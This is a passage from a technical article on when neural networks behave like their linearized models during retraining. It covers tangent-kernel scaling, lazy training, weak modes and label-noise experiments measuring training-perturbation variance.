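With the 1/√m scaling, the error is ε²/(2√m), which goes to zero as the width m grows. With the 1/m scaling, the error is ε²/2 at any width, because each unit has so little influence that all the units must change noticeably to move the output. The 1/m scaling is known as the mean-field scaling, and its extension to deep networks is the maximal-update parameterization, or μP. Both allow feature learning in infinitely wide networks.

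The second derivatives are smaller with the 1/m scaling, but the squared length of the gradient shrinks just as fast. The useful quantity is their ratio, which is 1/(cm) in this example.

If half the units had output weight −1, their quadratic errors would cancel those of the other half. With random output weights, the errors partly cancel. But the row of J would still change by a fraction ε/(cm) of its length, so the linear approximation would get worse as training continued.

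Most practical code uses neither scaling explicitly. It draws each weight with variance of about 1/m and leaves out the factor 1/√m. Liu and colleagues show that this multiplies the tangent kernel and the second derivatives by the same factor, so their ratio still falls as 1/√m. Tsipory and colleagues point out that practical networks with this standard parameterization learn features, even though it rules out feature learning in the infinite-width limit with small steps. These networks are evidently far from the limit, or train with steps too large for the limit to apply.

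### Lazy training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, introduced the term "lazy training" for runs in which the network and its linearized model stay close until training stops. They compare two effects of one gradient step, the relative fall in the loss and the relative change in J. For the squared loss, training is lazy if

κ = (initial error) × ‖∇²f‖/s_1²

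is much smaller than 1, where ‖∇²f‖ now measures the second derivatives of all the outputs together. For random two-layer networks whose units average to zero, they show that κ is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(cm). It vanishes with width if c = 1/√m but not necessarily if c = 1/m, in agreement with the table.

Narrow networks can also train lazily. If a model's outputs start at zero, multiplying them by a large constant α reduces κ in proportion to 1/α, so almost any smooth model can be made lazy. When retraining starts from an exact fit, the initial error is ‖ε‖, so a small enough change in the targets also makes κ small, at any width and under either scaling. With the 1/√m scaling, κ stays small for larger changes as the network gets wider.

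Liu and colleagues object to lazy training as an explanation of why very wide networks are nearly linear. At random initialization the error is not small, and nobody rescales the outputs, so κ can be small only because the second derivatives are. They also reject the common explanation that the weights hardly move. Each weight does move less in a wider network, but the length of the whole weight change stays the same, as in the first two rows of the table, and the quadratic error in the linear approximation depends on that length. Their account concerns the curvature factor in κ, so it is compatible with lazy training, which concerns the error factor.

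Lazy training from random weights often gives poor predictions. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer networks to imitate a network with three hidden units, on inputs with 100 dimensions. As width grew, test error rose with the 1/√m scaling but stayed close to zero with the 1/m scaling. They also trained widened image classifiers on CIFAR-10, either normally or with the outputs multiplied by ten million:

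| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, normal | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, normal | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Other linear methods that learn no features reached 82% to 84% on the same test. The gap isn't evidence against the linear approximation for retraining, because these lazy networks used the Jacobian at random weights. A model linearized around w* uses the Jacobian at the trained weights, which reflects any features the network has learned.

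A network can also be lazy in only some of its layers. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) calls a layer lazy with respect to a group of weights if updating only those weights changes the layer's output as its linearization predicts. It reports better generalization when no layer is lazy with respect to any group.

### Weak modes need more width

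The low training accuracy of the lazy classifiers is surprising, because a linear model with so many weights should be able to fit its training set. Chizat and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to poor conditioning. The linearized model learns weak modes too slowly, and these modes also make the linear approximation less accurate in a real network.

Fitting a target shift ε can require a weight change of norm up to ‖ε‖/s_min, where s_min is the Jacobian's smallest nonzero singular value. If ‖∇²f‖ is about 1/√m at width m, the quadratic error in one output can be as large as ‖ε‖²/(2s_min²√m). Keeping this error to a fixed fraction of ‖ε‖ therefore requires a width proportional to ‖ε‖²/s_min⁴, so halving s_min raises the required width sixteenfold.

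In the running example, J has singular values 3 and 0.1. Suppose it is the Jacobian of a network with ‖∇²f‖ = 1/√m for both outputs, and that an error of 0.03 is acceptable:

| Retraining, with η = 0.1 | Squared length of δ | Largest quadratic error | Sufficient width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise only the first target by 0.3, to convergence | 0.01 | 0.005/√m | 1 |
| Raise both targets by 0.3, stop after 100 steps | 0.09 | 0.046/√m | 3 |
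| Raise both targets by 0.3, to convergence | 9.01 | 4.5/√m | about 23,000 |

The network has to be wide only if it is trained fully along the weak mode. Early stopping limits the fitting of noise and also keeps the weights where the linear approximation is accurate. Arpit warns that large label noise can push a retrained network out of the linear regime. The amount of noise needed to do this depends on the spectrum, because most of the resulting weight change lies along the weakest modes.

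The criterion κ misses this problem because it contains the largest singular value instead of the smallest. Chizat and colleagues also prove a guarantee for training to convergence, which does involve the smallest. Applied to retraining from an exact fit, it requires J to have rank n and

‖ε‖ < s_min³/(32 s_1 L),

where L is the maximum rate at which J changes with the weights. With L = 1/√m, the third row of the table would need about 1.7 billion units, compared with 23,000 by the direct estimate. Like the Oymak–Soltanolkotabi theorem, this one has to allow for a shift that lies entirely along the weakest mode.

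Chizat and colleagues give a bound without s_min for training of limited length. After K steps with a learning rate of about 1/s_1², the gap between the network and its linearized model, as a fraction of ‖ε‖, is at most about K²L‖ε‖/s_1². Conditioning still affects this bound through K, because fitting mode i takes roughly (s_1/s_i)² steps of this size. The weak mode here takes about 900 steps, which makes K² about 810,000. They recommend the bound for large or ill-conditioned problems, where training usually stops long before convergence.

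### From random weights to trained weights

All the width results so far start from random weights, but retraining starts from w*. Suppose the bound on the second derivatives holds within a distance R of the random initial weights, and training moved the weights a distance D to reach w*. If D is less than R, the same bound holds within R − D of w*, which may be enough room for retraining. But the bound also means that J changed little on the way to w*, so the theorem covers only reference models whose Jacobian is close to its initial value.

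In many useful networks, J changes substantially during training. In the ResNet-20 experiment of Oymak and colleagues, for example, the strong modes became much better aligned with the correct labels, so J must have changed a lot. The linear approximation may still be good near w*, because J can change little over a short retraining run even if it changed greatly over the original training run. Showing this requires separate evidence about the curvature near w*.

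The inequality that Liu and colleagues derive for the second derivatives holds at every weight setting, so it also applies to trained networks. They use randomness only to show that the quantities in it are small. One of these is the largest derivative of the output with respect to a single hidden unit. If a trained network's output depends on many units to a similar degree, and its layers do not amplify changes strongly, its second derivatives are still small. But if training has concentrated the output's dependence on a few units, this largest derivative no longer shrinks with width, and the inequality no longer guarantees small second derivatives.

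### Wide networks that keep learning features

A theory of infinitely wide networks can include feature learning. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) studies networks with the 1/m output scaling that train on one task and then on another. The output is divided by γ_1 during training on the first task and by γ_2 during training on the second. A small γ makes training lazy, much as a large α does, and a larger γ allows more feature learning.

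When γ_2 approaches zero, the second stage becomes regression with a fixed kernel that the first stage shaped. The earlier theorems don't cover this case, in which the reference model has learned features but retraining is still linear. When γ_2 stays above zero, the features keep changing during the second stage however wide the network is, so width alone doesn't determine whether fine-tuning is linear.

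They solve a simple version exactly. A two-layer linear network learns one linear rule from unlimited data, then freezes its hidden layer and learns a second rule by adjusting only its output weights. The first stage strengthens the kernel in a single direction, that of the first rule, by an amount χ = √(1 + γ_1²) − 1. Let a be the alignment between the two rules and ρ the number of new examples per input dimension, with ρ below 1. The fraction of the second rule's variance left unexplained on new inputs is

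(1 − ρ)(1 − a²(1 − 1/(1 + χρ)²)).

Without pretraining, it is 1 − ρ. With γ_1 = 3 and ρ = 0.5, pretraining lowers it from 0.5 to 0.12 if the rules are identical, and to 0.40 if a = 0.5. The first task creates a strong mode, and the second task benefits to the extent that it lies along that mode.

Stronger feature learning isn't always better. With limited first-stage data, the strengthened direction is partly noise, and pretraining can do harm. In the extreme case, only one feature remains and every other mode has a singular value of zero. The unexplained fraction in that case is 1 − a² even with plenty of first-stage data, or 0.75 for a = 0.5, and more second-task examples don't reduce it.

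Lauditi and colleagues also tested the theory on nonlinear networks with 20,000 hidden units. They pretrained on 10,000 images from two CIFAR-10 classes and fine-tuned on 200 images from two others. Pretraining lowered the test loss at every value of γ_2 they tried, and the theory predicted the results well. As γ_2 increased, the inputs to the hidden units moved further from the bell-shaped distribution of a random network, which shows that the networks still learned features during fine-tuning despite their width.

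Fine-tuning can even be close to linear for some parts of a rule and strongly nonlinear for others. In the model of Anguita and colleagues, described earlier, the minimum-norm rule holds for coefficient changes that are small compared with a scale √k. If the two layers start out balanced,

√k = 2c_0 + 2√(c_0² + b²) + v²,

where c_0 measures the size of the initial weights, b is the coefficient learned in pretraining, and v is the value at which the output weights restart. Take c_0 = 0.01 and v = 0.1. The scale is 2.03 for a coefficient that pretraining set to 1, and 0.05 for one that it left at zero. A change of 0.2 is small by the first standard and large by the second. Restarting the output weights at 3 instead raises the two scales to about 11 and 9. Fine-tuning is then lazy for both coefficients, but pretraining makes little difference to which solution it reaches.

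Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, keep the pretrained coefficients instead of resetting the output. Each coefficient is a product uv, as in the two-weight example of the last section, and they start with u² − v² = 2μ for a small μ. With very small steps, fine-tuning reaches the exact fit with the lowest total cost, where the cost of changing a coefficient depends on its starting value. For small changes this cost agrees with the linearized model, in which a change Δ costs Δ²/(2s²) with s² = u² + v². For larger changes the two can be far apart. With μ = 0.001:

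| Change in the coefficient | s² at the start | Cost in the linearized model | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| From 0 to 1 | 0.002 | 250 | 3.3 |

The linearized model is roughly accurate for changes to an existing coefficient, but it overstates the difficulty of introducing a new one by a factor of about 76. A coefficient at zero corresponds to a very weak mode, which becomes much stronger as soon as u and v start to grow. Real fine-tuning therefore introduces new coefficients far more readily than one would predict from the singular values at w*. Declèves and colleagues prove that this helps when the true rule has few nonzero coefficients and pretraining has found some of them with the right signs.

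Something similar can happen in a nonlinear network. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) criticizes some earlier fine-tuning theory for amounting to a linear adaptation around the pretrained weights. It describes a setting where fine-tuning learns a feature that the pretrained network lacked and that training from random weights would not have found.

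### Narrow layers and nonlinear outputs

Some very wide networks are not close to linear, even with the 1/√m scaling. Liu and colleagues' bound depends on the width of the narrowest hidden layer. They prove that if a middle layer has a single unit, the second derivatives can stay above a positive constant however wide the other layers are. A small change in that unit's output affects every unit in the next layer, so the quadratic effects add up instead of staying separate.

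In one experiment, networks with a middle layer of 3 to 1,000 units between two layers of 10,000 units each were trained on 60 synthetic data points. The relative change in the tangent kernel during training fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the middle layer's width.

A nonlinear function φ applied to the output has a similar effect. The second derivatives of φ(f) are

φ''(f) ∇f ∇fᵀ + φ'(f) ∇²f,

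where ∇f is the gradient of f. The second part shrinks with width, but the first doesn't, because the gradient keeps its length. For example, suppose φ is the sigmoid function, which turns f into a probability. Its slope is 0.09 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.25 at 0.5. Moving one example from 0.9 to 0.5 multiplies its diagonal entry in the tangent kernel by (0.25/0.09)², or about 7.7, at any width. In experiments with up to a million hidden units, the kernel of a network with a linear output changed less and less as width grew. After Liu and colleagues added a softmax, which turns several outputs into probabilities, the kernel changed substantially at every width.

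Gradient descent on such a network still provably converges quickly if φ is steep enough everywhere and the network is sufficiently wide. The tangent kernel can change during training as long as it stays well conditioned.

### Classification

In classification, treating the softmax as part of the loss avoids the nonlinear output. Then f refers to the logits, which are the softmax's inputs. The logits are a linear function of the last hidden layer, so the 1/√m result applies to them.

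Cross-entropy loss causes a different problem, mentioned earlier. If each target gives probability 1 to the correct class, no finite logits reach zero loss, so the weights keep growing and eventually leave any ball of fixed size. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) proves that the network's kernel then differs from its infinite-width limit by at least a positive amount that doesn't depend on width.

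Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, restore the linear approximation by adding a penalty (λ/2)‖w − w_0‖² for distance from the initial weights w_0. With high probability, the logits of the network and of its linearized model then differ by at most

C(log m)^c/√m

on every input and at every time during training, where C and c don't depend on the width. The theorem assumes a sufficiently wide network and very small steps.

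The penalty works because it limits how far the weights can move. Training never raises the penalized loss, so the penalty can't exceed the initial loss ℓ_0, and the weights stay within √(2ℓ_0/λ) of where they started. This limit doesn't grow with width, so the second-derivative bound applies throughout the run once the network is wide enough. The limit can still be large. For 1,000 examples from two classes, with predictions that start at chance, the summed loss starts at about 693, and λ = 0.01 allows a distance of up to 372.

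Targets that give every class some probability, as in label smoothing, also work without a penalty, because finite logits then minimize the loss. The width required grows as the smoothing gets weaker. Plenk and colleagues compared these options on a four-layer network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. The tangent kernel diverged with ordinary labels and settled some way from its initial value with label smoothing. With a penalty of λ = 0.01, it stayed almost constant, even at fairly small widths.

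For retraining, the natural counterpart is a penalty on distance from w*. The theorem doesn't cover this directly because it assumes random initial weights. The argument about distance applies unchanged, but the bound on second derivatives near w* would need separate support, as it does for the squared loss.

The penalty also removes the need for a lower bound on the smallest singular value. For the squared loss, it is the ridge penalty from earlier, which limits the displacement along mode i to at most |u_i·ε|/(2√λ), however weak the mode is. The whole weight change therefore has length at most ‖ε‖/(2√λ) in the linearized model. In the running example, λ = 0.01 halves the displacement along the weak mode. This cuts the quadratic error to about a quarter and the width needed to about a sixteenth, but it leaves half of the shift along that mode unlearned.

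## Experiments on networks small enough to decompose in full

A computer can calculate and decompose the whole Jacobian of a network with a thousand training outputs and up to a few million weights. The formulas then give numerical predictions, and retraining the network tests them.

### TPV at six widths

Arpit made this comparison for ReLU networks with two hidden layers of equal width and a single output. Each of the 1,000 training inputs consisted of 20 independent standard normal numbers, and the target was a random linear combination of them. The widths were 128, 256, 512, 800, 1,024 and 1,600, giving the networks between about 19,000 and 2.6 million weights. Even the narrowest network had 19 times as many weights as there were training outputs.

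For each width, Arpit first trained a reference model on noiseless targets for 800 full-batch steps, then decomposed its J and estimated the alignments B_ii on new inputs. The predicted TPV is σ² Σ_i B_ii/s_i². To measure TPV, Arpit returned to w*, added fresh noise to the training targets and retrained for 500 steps, repeating this 50 times at each noise level. The measured value is the average squared distance between the predictions of the retrained networks and those of the reference model. The results had these trends:

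| | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted TPV | falls with width | falls with width |
| Measured TPV | falls with width, close to the prediction in wide networks | falls with width, close to the prediction in wide networks |
| Measured training-set TPV | falls with width | rises with width toward σ² |

The sum over modes depends only on the reference model, so the predicted TPV is exactly 100 times larger at σ = 0.1 than at σ = 0.01. The agreement in wide networks is good evidence for the formula because none of its constants come from the retraining runs.

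In narrow networks the measured values differed more from the prediction. Arpit attributes this to a less accurate linear approximation, but incomplete training could have the same effect. The formula assumes that training fits all the noise along every mode. With a learning rate of 0.005 and a momentum of 0.9, which makes each step about ten times as effective, 500 steps fit about two thirds of the noise along a mode with s_i² = 40 (or s_i² = 20 if the training loss has no factor of ½). Weaker modes fit less. With the usual initialization, the singular values grow with width, so wide networks come closer to a complete fit.

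Arpit takes the fall in the predicted value as confirmation that width improves the conditioning of J. Width may do so, but the predicted value is a sum that can also fall because new inputs depend less on the weak modes, and the total alone can't distinguish the two effects. The reference models' test loss also fell with width. With only six networks that improve steadily on both measures, this correlation provides little evidence about whether low TPV causes, or even reliably indicates, good predictions.

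The task is also unusually easy. Linear regression on the 20 inputs would fit the noiseless targets exactly, with a TPV of only about 0.02σ². The experiment therefore provides poor evidence on whether widening a network is a sensible way to handle label noise, though it tests the formula well.

### Why the noise level matters

In the training-set row of the table, TPV falls with width at one noise level and rises with width at another. This can't happen in the linearized model when training starts from a converged reference, because the ratio of TPV to σ² then doesn't depend on σ. Stopping early doesn't explain the pattern either, because 500 steps fit the same fraction of large noise as of small noise. Either the networks weren't linear enough or the reference models hadn't converged. The analysis below is an inference from the experiment's design, not a result that Arpit reports.

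Suppose the reference model still has errors e = y − f(w*) on the clean targets. Arpit added the noise to the true targets in this experiment, so retraining from w* had to fit ε + e, not just ε. Let φ_i be the fraction of its share that mode i absorbs during retraining. In the linearized model, averaging over the noise gives

training-set TPV = (σ²/n) Σ_i φ_i² + (1/n) Σ_i φ_i²(u_i·e)².

The first part is the effect of the noise. The second is a drift that would happen without noise, as the network keeps learning the original task. This drift doesn't depend on σ, so it matters most when the noise is small.

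The drift is negligible only if the reference model's squared error is much smaller than the noise variance, at least along the modes that retraining can still move. At σ = 0.01, the noise variance is 0.0001. The targets have a variance of about 20, because the linear rule has 20 standard normal coefficients, so the noise variance is about one part in 200,000 of the target variance. The reference model had only 800 steps to reach that precision, 1.6 times as many as the retraining runs.

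Two imaginary networks show how this can reverse the trend. The narrow one absorbs less of the noise but has more left to learn:

| | Noise part divided by σ² | Drift | Training-set TPV/σ² at σ = 0.01 | Training-set TPV/σ² at σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.50 | 0.0005 | 5.50 | 0.55 |
| Wide | 0.95 | 0.00001 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Training-set TPV falls with width at the smaller noise level because the drift shrinks, but rises toward σ² at the larger one because the wide network fits more of the noise. Both trends match the experiment. This explanation depends on measuring distance from the reference model's outputs, as in Arpit's formula for measured TPV, because measuring variance around the average of the 50 retrained networks would remove the drift.

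Arpit reports that the networks fit the larger noise but not the smaller. Leftover errors can't produce that pattern, because they can only make the ratio of TPV to σ² higher at the smaller noise level than at the larger. If training-set TPV really was well below σ² at σ = 0.01 and close to it at σ = 0.1, the cause must be nonlinearity. For example, larger weight changes might strengthen weak modes enough for the network to fit them in the time available.

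Two results make nonlinearity less likely to be the main cause. In the wide networks, predictions on new inputs still followed the linear formula at σ = 0.1. Training-set TPV also came closest to σ² in those networks, where the linear approximation should be most accurate.

Arpit ran the experiment at σ = 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, which is enough to separate the explanations by plotting training-set TPV against σ² for each width. Leftover errors alone would give a straight line that meets the vertical axis above zero, while nonlinearity would bend the line. Adding the noise to the reference model's own outputs, as Arpit did in the weight-decay comparison described earlier, avoids the problem because e is then exactly zero.

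### Training and new inputs in 324 configurations

In a larger set of experiments, Arpit tested only whether TPV on the training inputs matches TPV on new ones. The targets came from a linear rule, a single ReLU unit or a sum of ten ReLU units, and the inputs had 10, 20 or 50 dimensions. The networks had three different depths and a width of 1 or 256. For label noise, Arpit tested each of these 54 combinations at two noise levels, σ = 0.005 and σ = 0.01, which gave 108 configurations with 20 retraining runs each. For minibatch noise, he tested each combination with two learning rates and two batch sizes, which gave 216 configurations, and took about 40 snapshots along a single run of each.

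With 1,000 training examples, the two kinds of TPV stayed close across more than five orders of magnitude. They agreed equally well whether the network predicted well or badly on new inputs. They also agreed at width 1, which surprised Arpit because the theorem linking them assumes very wide networks.

Width 1 gives this result because there are many more training examples than weights. A network with one unit per layer and at most 50 inputs has no more than about 60 weights, and the training set has 1,000 examples. That is plenty to measure how strongly the network's output on a typical input depends on each direction in which the weights can move. Linear regression with 60 features would have a TPV of 0.060σ² on the training set and 0.064σ² on new inputs. The theorem describes a different reason for the two TPVs to agree.

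The agreement between TPV on the training set and on new inputs is harder to explain at width 256, because these networks have at least 3,000 weights and could fit the noise completely. In the linearized model, complete fitting gives a training-set TPV of σ², whatever the TPV on new inputs. But retraining lasted only 200 full-batch steps, with a learning rate that decayed from 0.002 to zero. This is about one twelfth of the training in the width sweep, and only modes with s_i² of several hundred had time to absorb most of their noise. Such strong modes usually reflect broad patterns that new inputs share, so B_ii is close to s_i²/n and the two TPV values agree. Weak modes, where the two would differ most, hardly moved. Longer retraining might therefore have produced a gap like the one at σ = 0.1 in the width sweep.

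Leftover errors may also have improved the agreement, because Arpit again added the noise to the true targets in these experiments. A network that is still learning a smooth rule changes its predictions by similar amounts on training and new inputs, and this shared change would bring the two values closer together even if the effects of the noise differed.

### Ten training examples

The agreement broke down when Arpit kept the width at 256 and cut the training set to ten examples. According to the experiment's description, the reference models were still trained on 1,000 examples, so only the retraining used the smaller set.

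Arpit attributes the failure to the law of large numbers, because an average over ten inputs is a poor estimate of the average over all inputs. This chance error could raise or lower the training-set value, but the ten inputs also determine the directions in which the weights move, which raises it. In linear regression with 50 features and ten examples, training-set TPV is σ² and TPV on new inputs is 0.26σ², even after averaging over many datasets. Measuring the change on ten inputs not used in retraining would separate the two causes, since only the chance error would remain.

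### The linearity check

Arpit discarded runs in which the weights had moved too far for the linear approximation to hold. To test each run, Arpit moved the weights 1% of the way from w* to their new values, recorded the change in the outputs and multiplied it by 100. Arpit rejected the run if the mean squared difference between this extrapolation and the actual change in the outputs, measured on 128 training inputs, was more than a thousandth of the mean squared actual change. In the remaining runs, the linear approximation was therefore off by at most about 3% of the change. Arpit also dropped runs in which the training loss didn't fall.

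This filter is reasonable for testing a theorem about first-order changes. The results therefore show how well the two kinds of TPV agree when the network behaves linearly, but they don't measure how often it behaves that way. Anyone using training-set TPV in practice would have to run the same check first.

The results may also not carry over to real datasets, because the experiments drew every input from one isotropic Gaussian. The data therefore had no near-duplicates or rare categories, and new inputs never differed systematically from the training set. Real datasets have all three features, which are likely to create weak modes that matter on new inputs. The tasks were also all regressions, so the results may not apply to classification with cross-entropy loss.

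### Differentiating a whole training run

The label-noise experiments disturb the targets, but the theory also applies to displacements of the weights. Training should undo the part of a displacement that lies along strong modes and leave the part in the null space unchanged. Nora Belrose and Adam Scherlis tested something close to this in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*. They calculated the training Jacobian, which is the derivative of the final weights with respect to the initial ones, for a network with 64 hidden units and 4,810 weights that classified small images of handwritten digits.

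The singular values fall into three regions with gradual boundaries:

| Region | Directions | Effect of training on a small displacement | Counterpart in the linearized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaotic | about 500 | enlarges it, sometimes by orders of magnitude | none at a stable learning rate |
| Bulk | about 3,000 | leaves it almost unchanged | null space and very weak modes |
| Stable | about 750 | shrinks it | modes strong enough to fit |

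For plain gradient descent, the linearized model's training Jacobian is (I − ηJᵀJ)^t, where I is the identity matrix. This matrix is symmetric, so the model also predicts that a displacement along one of its singular directions should still lie along that direction after training. In the bulk, the measured incoming and outgoing directions were nearly identical. In the chaotic region, their cosine similarity was still above 0.6, whereas two random directions in a space of this size would typically have a similarity of about 0.01.

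The linearized model fails in the chaotic region. Training can enlarge a displacement this much only if the loss curves downward along some directions, and that curvature comes from the error-weighted part of the Hessian. This run started from random weights, where most outputs are wrong. Retraining from w* after a small change starts with small errors, so it should have a much smaller chaotic region, although Belrose and Scherlis didn't test this.

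They also tested how well the description holds for larger displacements by moving the initial weights along a single direction, by distances from 0.001 to 1,000, and repeating the training. Along a typical bulk direction, the final weights shifted by almost exactly the predicted amount over the whole range. Along the most strongly amplified direction, the prediction failed between 0.1 and 1, and beyond 1 most of the change in the final weights was in other directions.

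### The bulk and the null space

Belrose and Scherlis tested whether the bulk consists of directions that don't affect the outputs. They calculated the Jacobian of the network's log probabilities on held-out digit images, at random initial weights. Its singular values dropped sharply before the last 597, so the network had about 600 directions that barely changed its predictions. These directions overlapped strongly with the bulk.

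For images of white noise, the corresponding drop came before the last 65. Raising all ten logits by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities, and there are 65 independent ways to do this, one through each hidden unit's outgoing weights and one through the output biases. The other 530 or so null directions must come from the digit images. Blank pixels near the border are a likely source, because if a pixel is blank in every image, its 64 outgoing weights have no effect on the output. About eight such pixels would account for nearly all of the 530. They would also explain how a displacement of 1,000 can survive training, since a weight multiplied by zero has no effect, however large it is.

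The bulk is about five times larger than this null space. Its remaining directions presumably belong to modes that affect the outputs, but too weakly for 25 epochs of training to move the weights along them, as the theory predicts. These weak modes seem to matter more here than the exact null space.

Belrose and Scherlis also used white noise to test how the bulk affects predictions. They moved the trained weights one unit along each direction and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. On held-out digits, bulk directions had almost no effect, while chaotic and stable directions had a clear one. On white noise, all three had effects of roughly the same size. Most of the difference between the bulk and the other directions also disappeared on digits with inverted colours, where blank pixels become bright. A displacement along the bulk, which training leaves in place, therefore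 has little effect on predictions for inputs like the training data but can change predictions for other inputs. Tests on data from the same source as the training set won't detect those changes.

Training on white noise instead of digits made the bulk almost disappear. Shuffling the digits' labels had much less effect, and the new bulk still overlapped with the original far more than a random subspace would. The linearized model predicts this contrast because J depends on the inputs and weights but not on the targets. Networks with different random starting weights also had similar bulks. This is harder to derive from the linearized model alone because J differs at each starting point, but blank pixels would leave the same weights unconstrained by the data every time.

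Belrose and Scherlis then confined training to chosen subspaces. Gradient descent made no progress in the bulk alone, but it did about as well in the remaining directions as in unrestricted training. So the network needed fewer than 2,000 of its 4,810 directions to learn the task. That is still far more than ten, the number of classes. Other research had suggested that most of the gradient lies in a space of about that many dimensions.

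### A network ten times larger

Belrose and Scherlis repeated the first part of the analysis on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with 61,706 weights. They trained it for three epochs on MNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits. Most of the training Jacobian's singular values were again very close to one.

This network was trained with Adam, whose steps can have a component in the null space. In the linearized model, a null-space displacement still survives training. It changes no outputs and therefore no gradients, so Adam takes the same steps as it would without the displacement, and the final weights differ by exactly the original displacement. The same is true of any optimizer without weight decay whose steps depend only on the gradients.

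The training Jacobian has 3.8 billion entries, and finding its singular values took hundreds of processor-days. Belrose and Scherlis did not obtain the singular directions, so they couldn't check whether the bulk of the larger network overlaps with its null space. The training-set Jacobian takes less computation to decompose when there are few training outputs, as in Arpit's width sweep, but the computation also grows quickly once a network has many outputs and a large training set.

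## Measurements on larger networks

The main obstacle to decomposing J is the number of training outputs, not the number of weights. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) examines the tangent-kernel spectra of image classifiers with 4.8 to 11.1 million weights, trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. With ten outputs per image, each kernel has 10,000 rows and fills less than a gigabyte. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, so its kernel would have 1.28 billion rows and fill about 13 exabytes.

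### A solver that did not converge

Predicting the response to one particular draw of label noise doesn't require the whole decomposition. It is enough to find the vector α that satisfies

(JJᵀ + λI)α = ε,

because the weight change is then Jᵀα. The conjugate-gradient method finds α by successive approximation. It needs only products of the matrix with vectors, which automatic differentiation supplies without storing J.

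This calculation failed on MobileNetV2. Arpit used 2,000 to 4,000 training images, a ridge penalty λ and a rescaling meant to even out the spectrum. In almost every setting, the remaining error had stalled or was oscillating after hundreds of iterations. Spot checks of the matrix suggested eigenvalues spanning 10⁶ to 10⁸.

That phrase could mean that the largest eigenvalue is at least a million times the smallest, or that all the eigenvalues lie between 10⁶ and 10⁸, a ratio of at most 100. The failure supports the first reading, because the standard error bound guarantees that conjugate gradients reach 1% accuracy within about 27 iterations if the ratio is 100, but they may need 2,600 if it is 10⁶ and 26,000 if it is 10⁸. The ridge penalty adds λ to every eigenvalue, so JJᵀ alone must be at least as badly conditioned. Without the value of λ, the figures give only a rough lower limit on the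 condition number of JJᵀ.

### Perturb, retrain briefly and measure

Arpit therefore replaced the calculation with an experiment:

1. Record the trained network's outputs on the training images and add independent random noise to each. These are the new targets.
2. Starting from w*, train briefly on the squared error without weight decay. A penalty on distance from w* is optional, and most of the experiments left it out.
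3. Measure the squared change in the outputs, both on the training images and on new ones.
4. Repeat with fresh noise and average the results.

Using the network's own outputs as targets avoids the drift described in the last section. Batch normalization, which rescales activity using statistics of the current batch, must stay frozen, and dropout, which silences random units, must stay off. Otherwise the outputs would differ from the recorded ones even without noise. Every run also uses the same order of batches, so that only the noise differs. The training loss must also fall. On ImageNet, Arpit found the noisy targets extremely difficult to fit and had to choose the training settings carefully.

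The main comparisons were:

| Images | Networks | Retraining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 at four widths | 10 epochs of SGD on 4,000 images, learning rate 10⁻⁴ | TPV falls with width |
| ImageNet | Seven pretrained architectures | 5 epochs of AdamW on 10,000 images, learning rate 10⁻⁸ | Lower TPV usually goes with higher accuracy |
| Pet photographs, 10% of labels wrong | Four pretrained architectures, five regularization settings each | 5 epochs of AdamW, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Lower TPV goes with higher accuracy within each architecture, less reliably between them |

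Training-set TPV stayed close to TPV on new images in the CIFAR and ImageNet comparisons. In a separate test on four pretrained ResNets, the two disagreed when Arpit retrained on a single image, mostly agreed with ten images and agreed closely with 10,000. In the synthetic experiments, ten examples had been far too few for the two to agree. Ten images probably worked better here because 50 epochs on them amount to only 50 small steps, too few for the network to adapt to those particular images.

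The wider MobileNets also had lower test loss. Accuracy and TPV both improved steadily with width across the four networks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of width from the effect of being a better classifier.

### What a short run measures

The TPV formula assumes that training fits the noise along every mode. In the CIFAR width comparison, training lasted 160 steps (ten epochs in batches of 256). Even at the largest stable learning rate for a momentum of 0.9, 160 full-batch steps would fit at most about 0.6% of the noise along a mode whose s_i² is a millionth of s_1². If s_i² is a hundred-millionth of s_1², the limit is about 0.006%. The weak modes that stopped the solver therefore contribute almost nothing to the measurement.

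If mode i absorbs a fraction φ_i of its share of the noise, it contributes σ²B_ii φ_i²/s_i² to TPV. For a weak mode, φ_i is about ηts_i², so the contribution is about σ²B_ii(ηt)²s_i². It shrinks as the mode gets weaker, whereas in the formula for full convergence it grows. A short run can even rank two networks the wrong way round. Take the running example, with singular values 3 and 0.1, and a second network in which the weak mode is ten times weaker. With B_ii = 1 throughout and η = 0.1, TPV is:

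| Length of retraining | s_2 = 0.1 | s_2 = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.121σ² | 0.111σ² |
| 100 steps | 1.02σ² | 0.121σ² |
| 1,000 steps | 40σ² | 1.10σ² |
| To convergence | 100σ² | 10,000σ² |

The second network looks more robust at 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, but it is a hundred times more sensitive at convergence.

The fall in training-set TPV measured in wider MobileNetV2 networks doesn't support Arpit's explanation based on conditioning, which is that width helps by making the smallest singular values larger. In the linearized model, training-set TPV per output is σ² times the average of φ_i² over all n outputs, so it can fall only if the network fits less of the noise. With the same learning rate and number of steps at every width, that suggests the wider networks have smaller singular values. The fall may still matter to anyone planning an equally short fine-tuning run.

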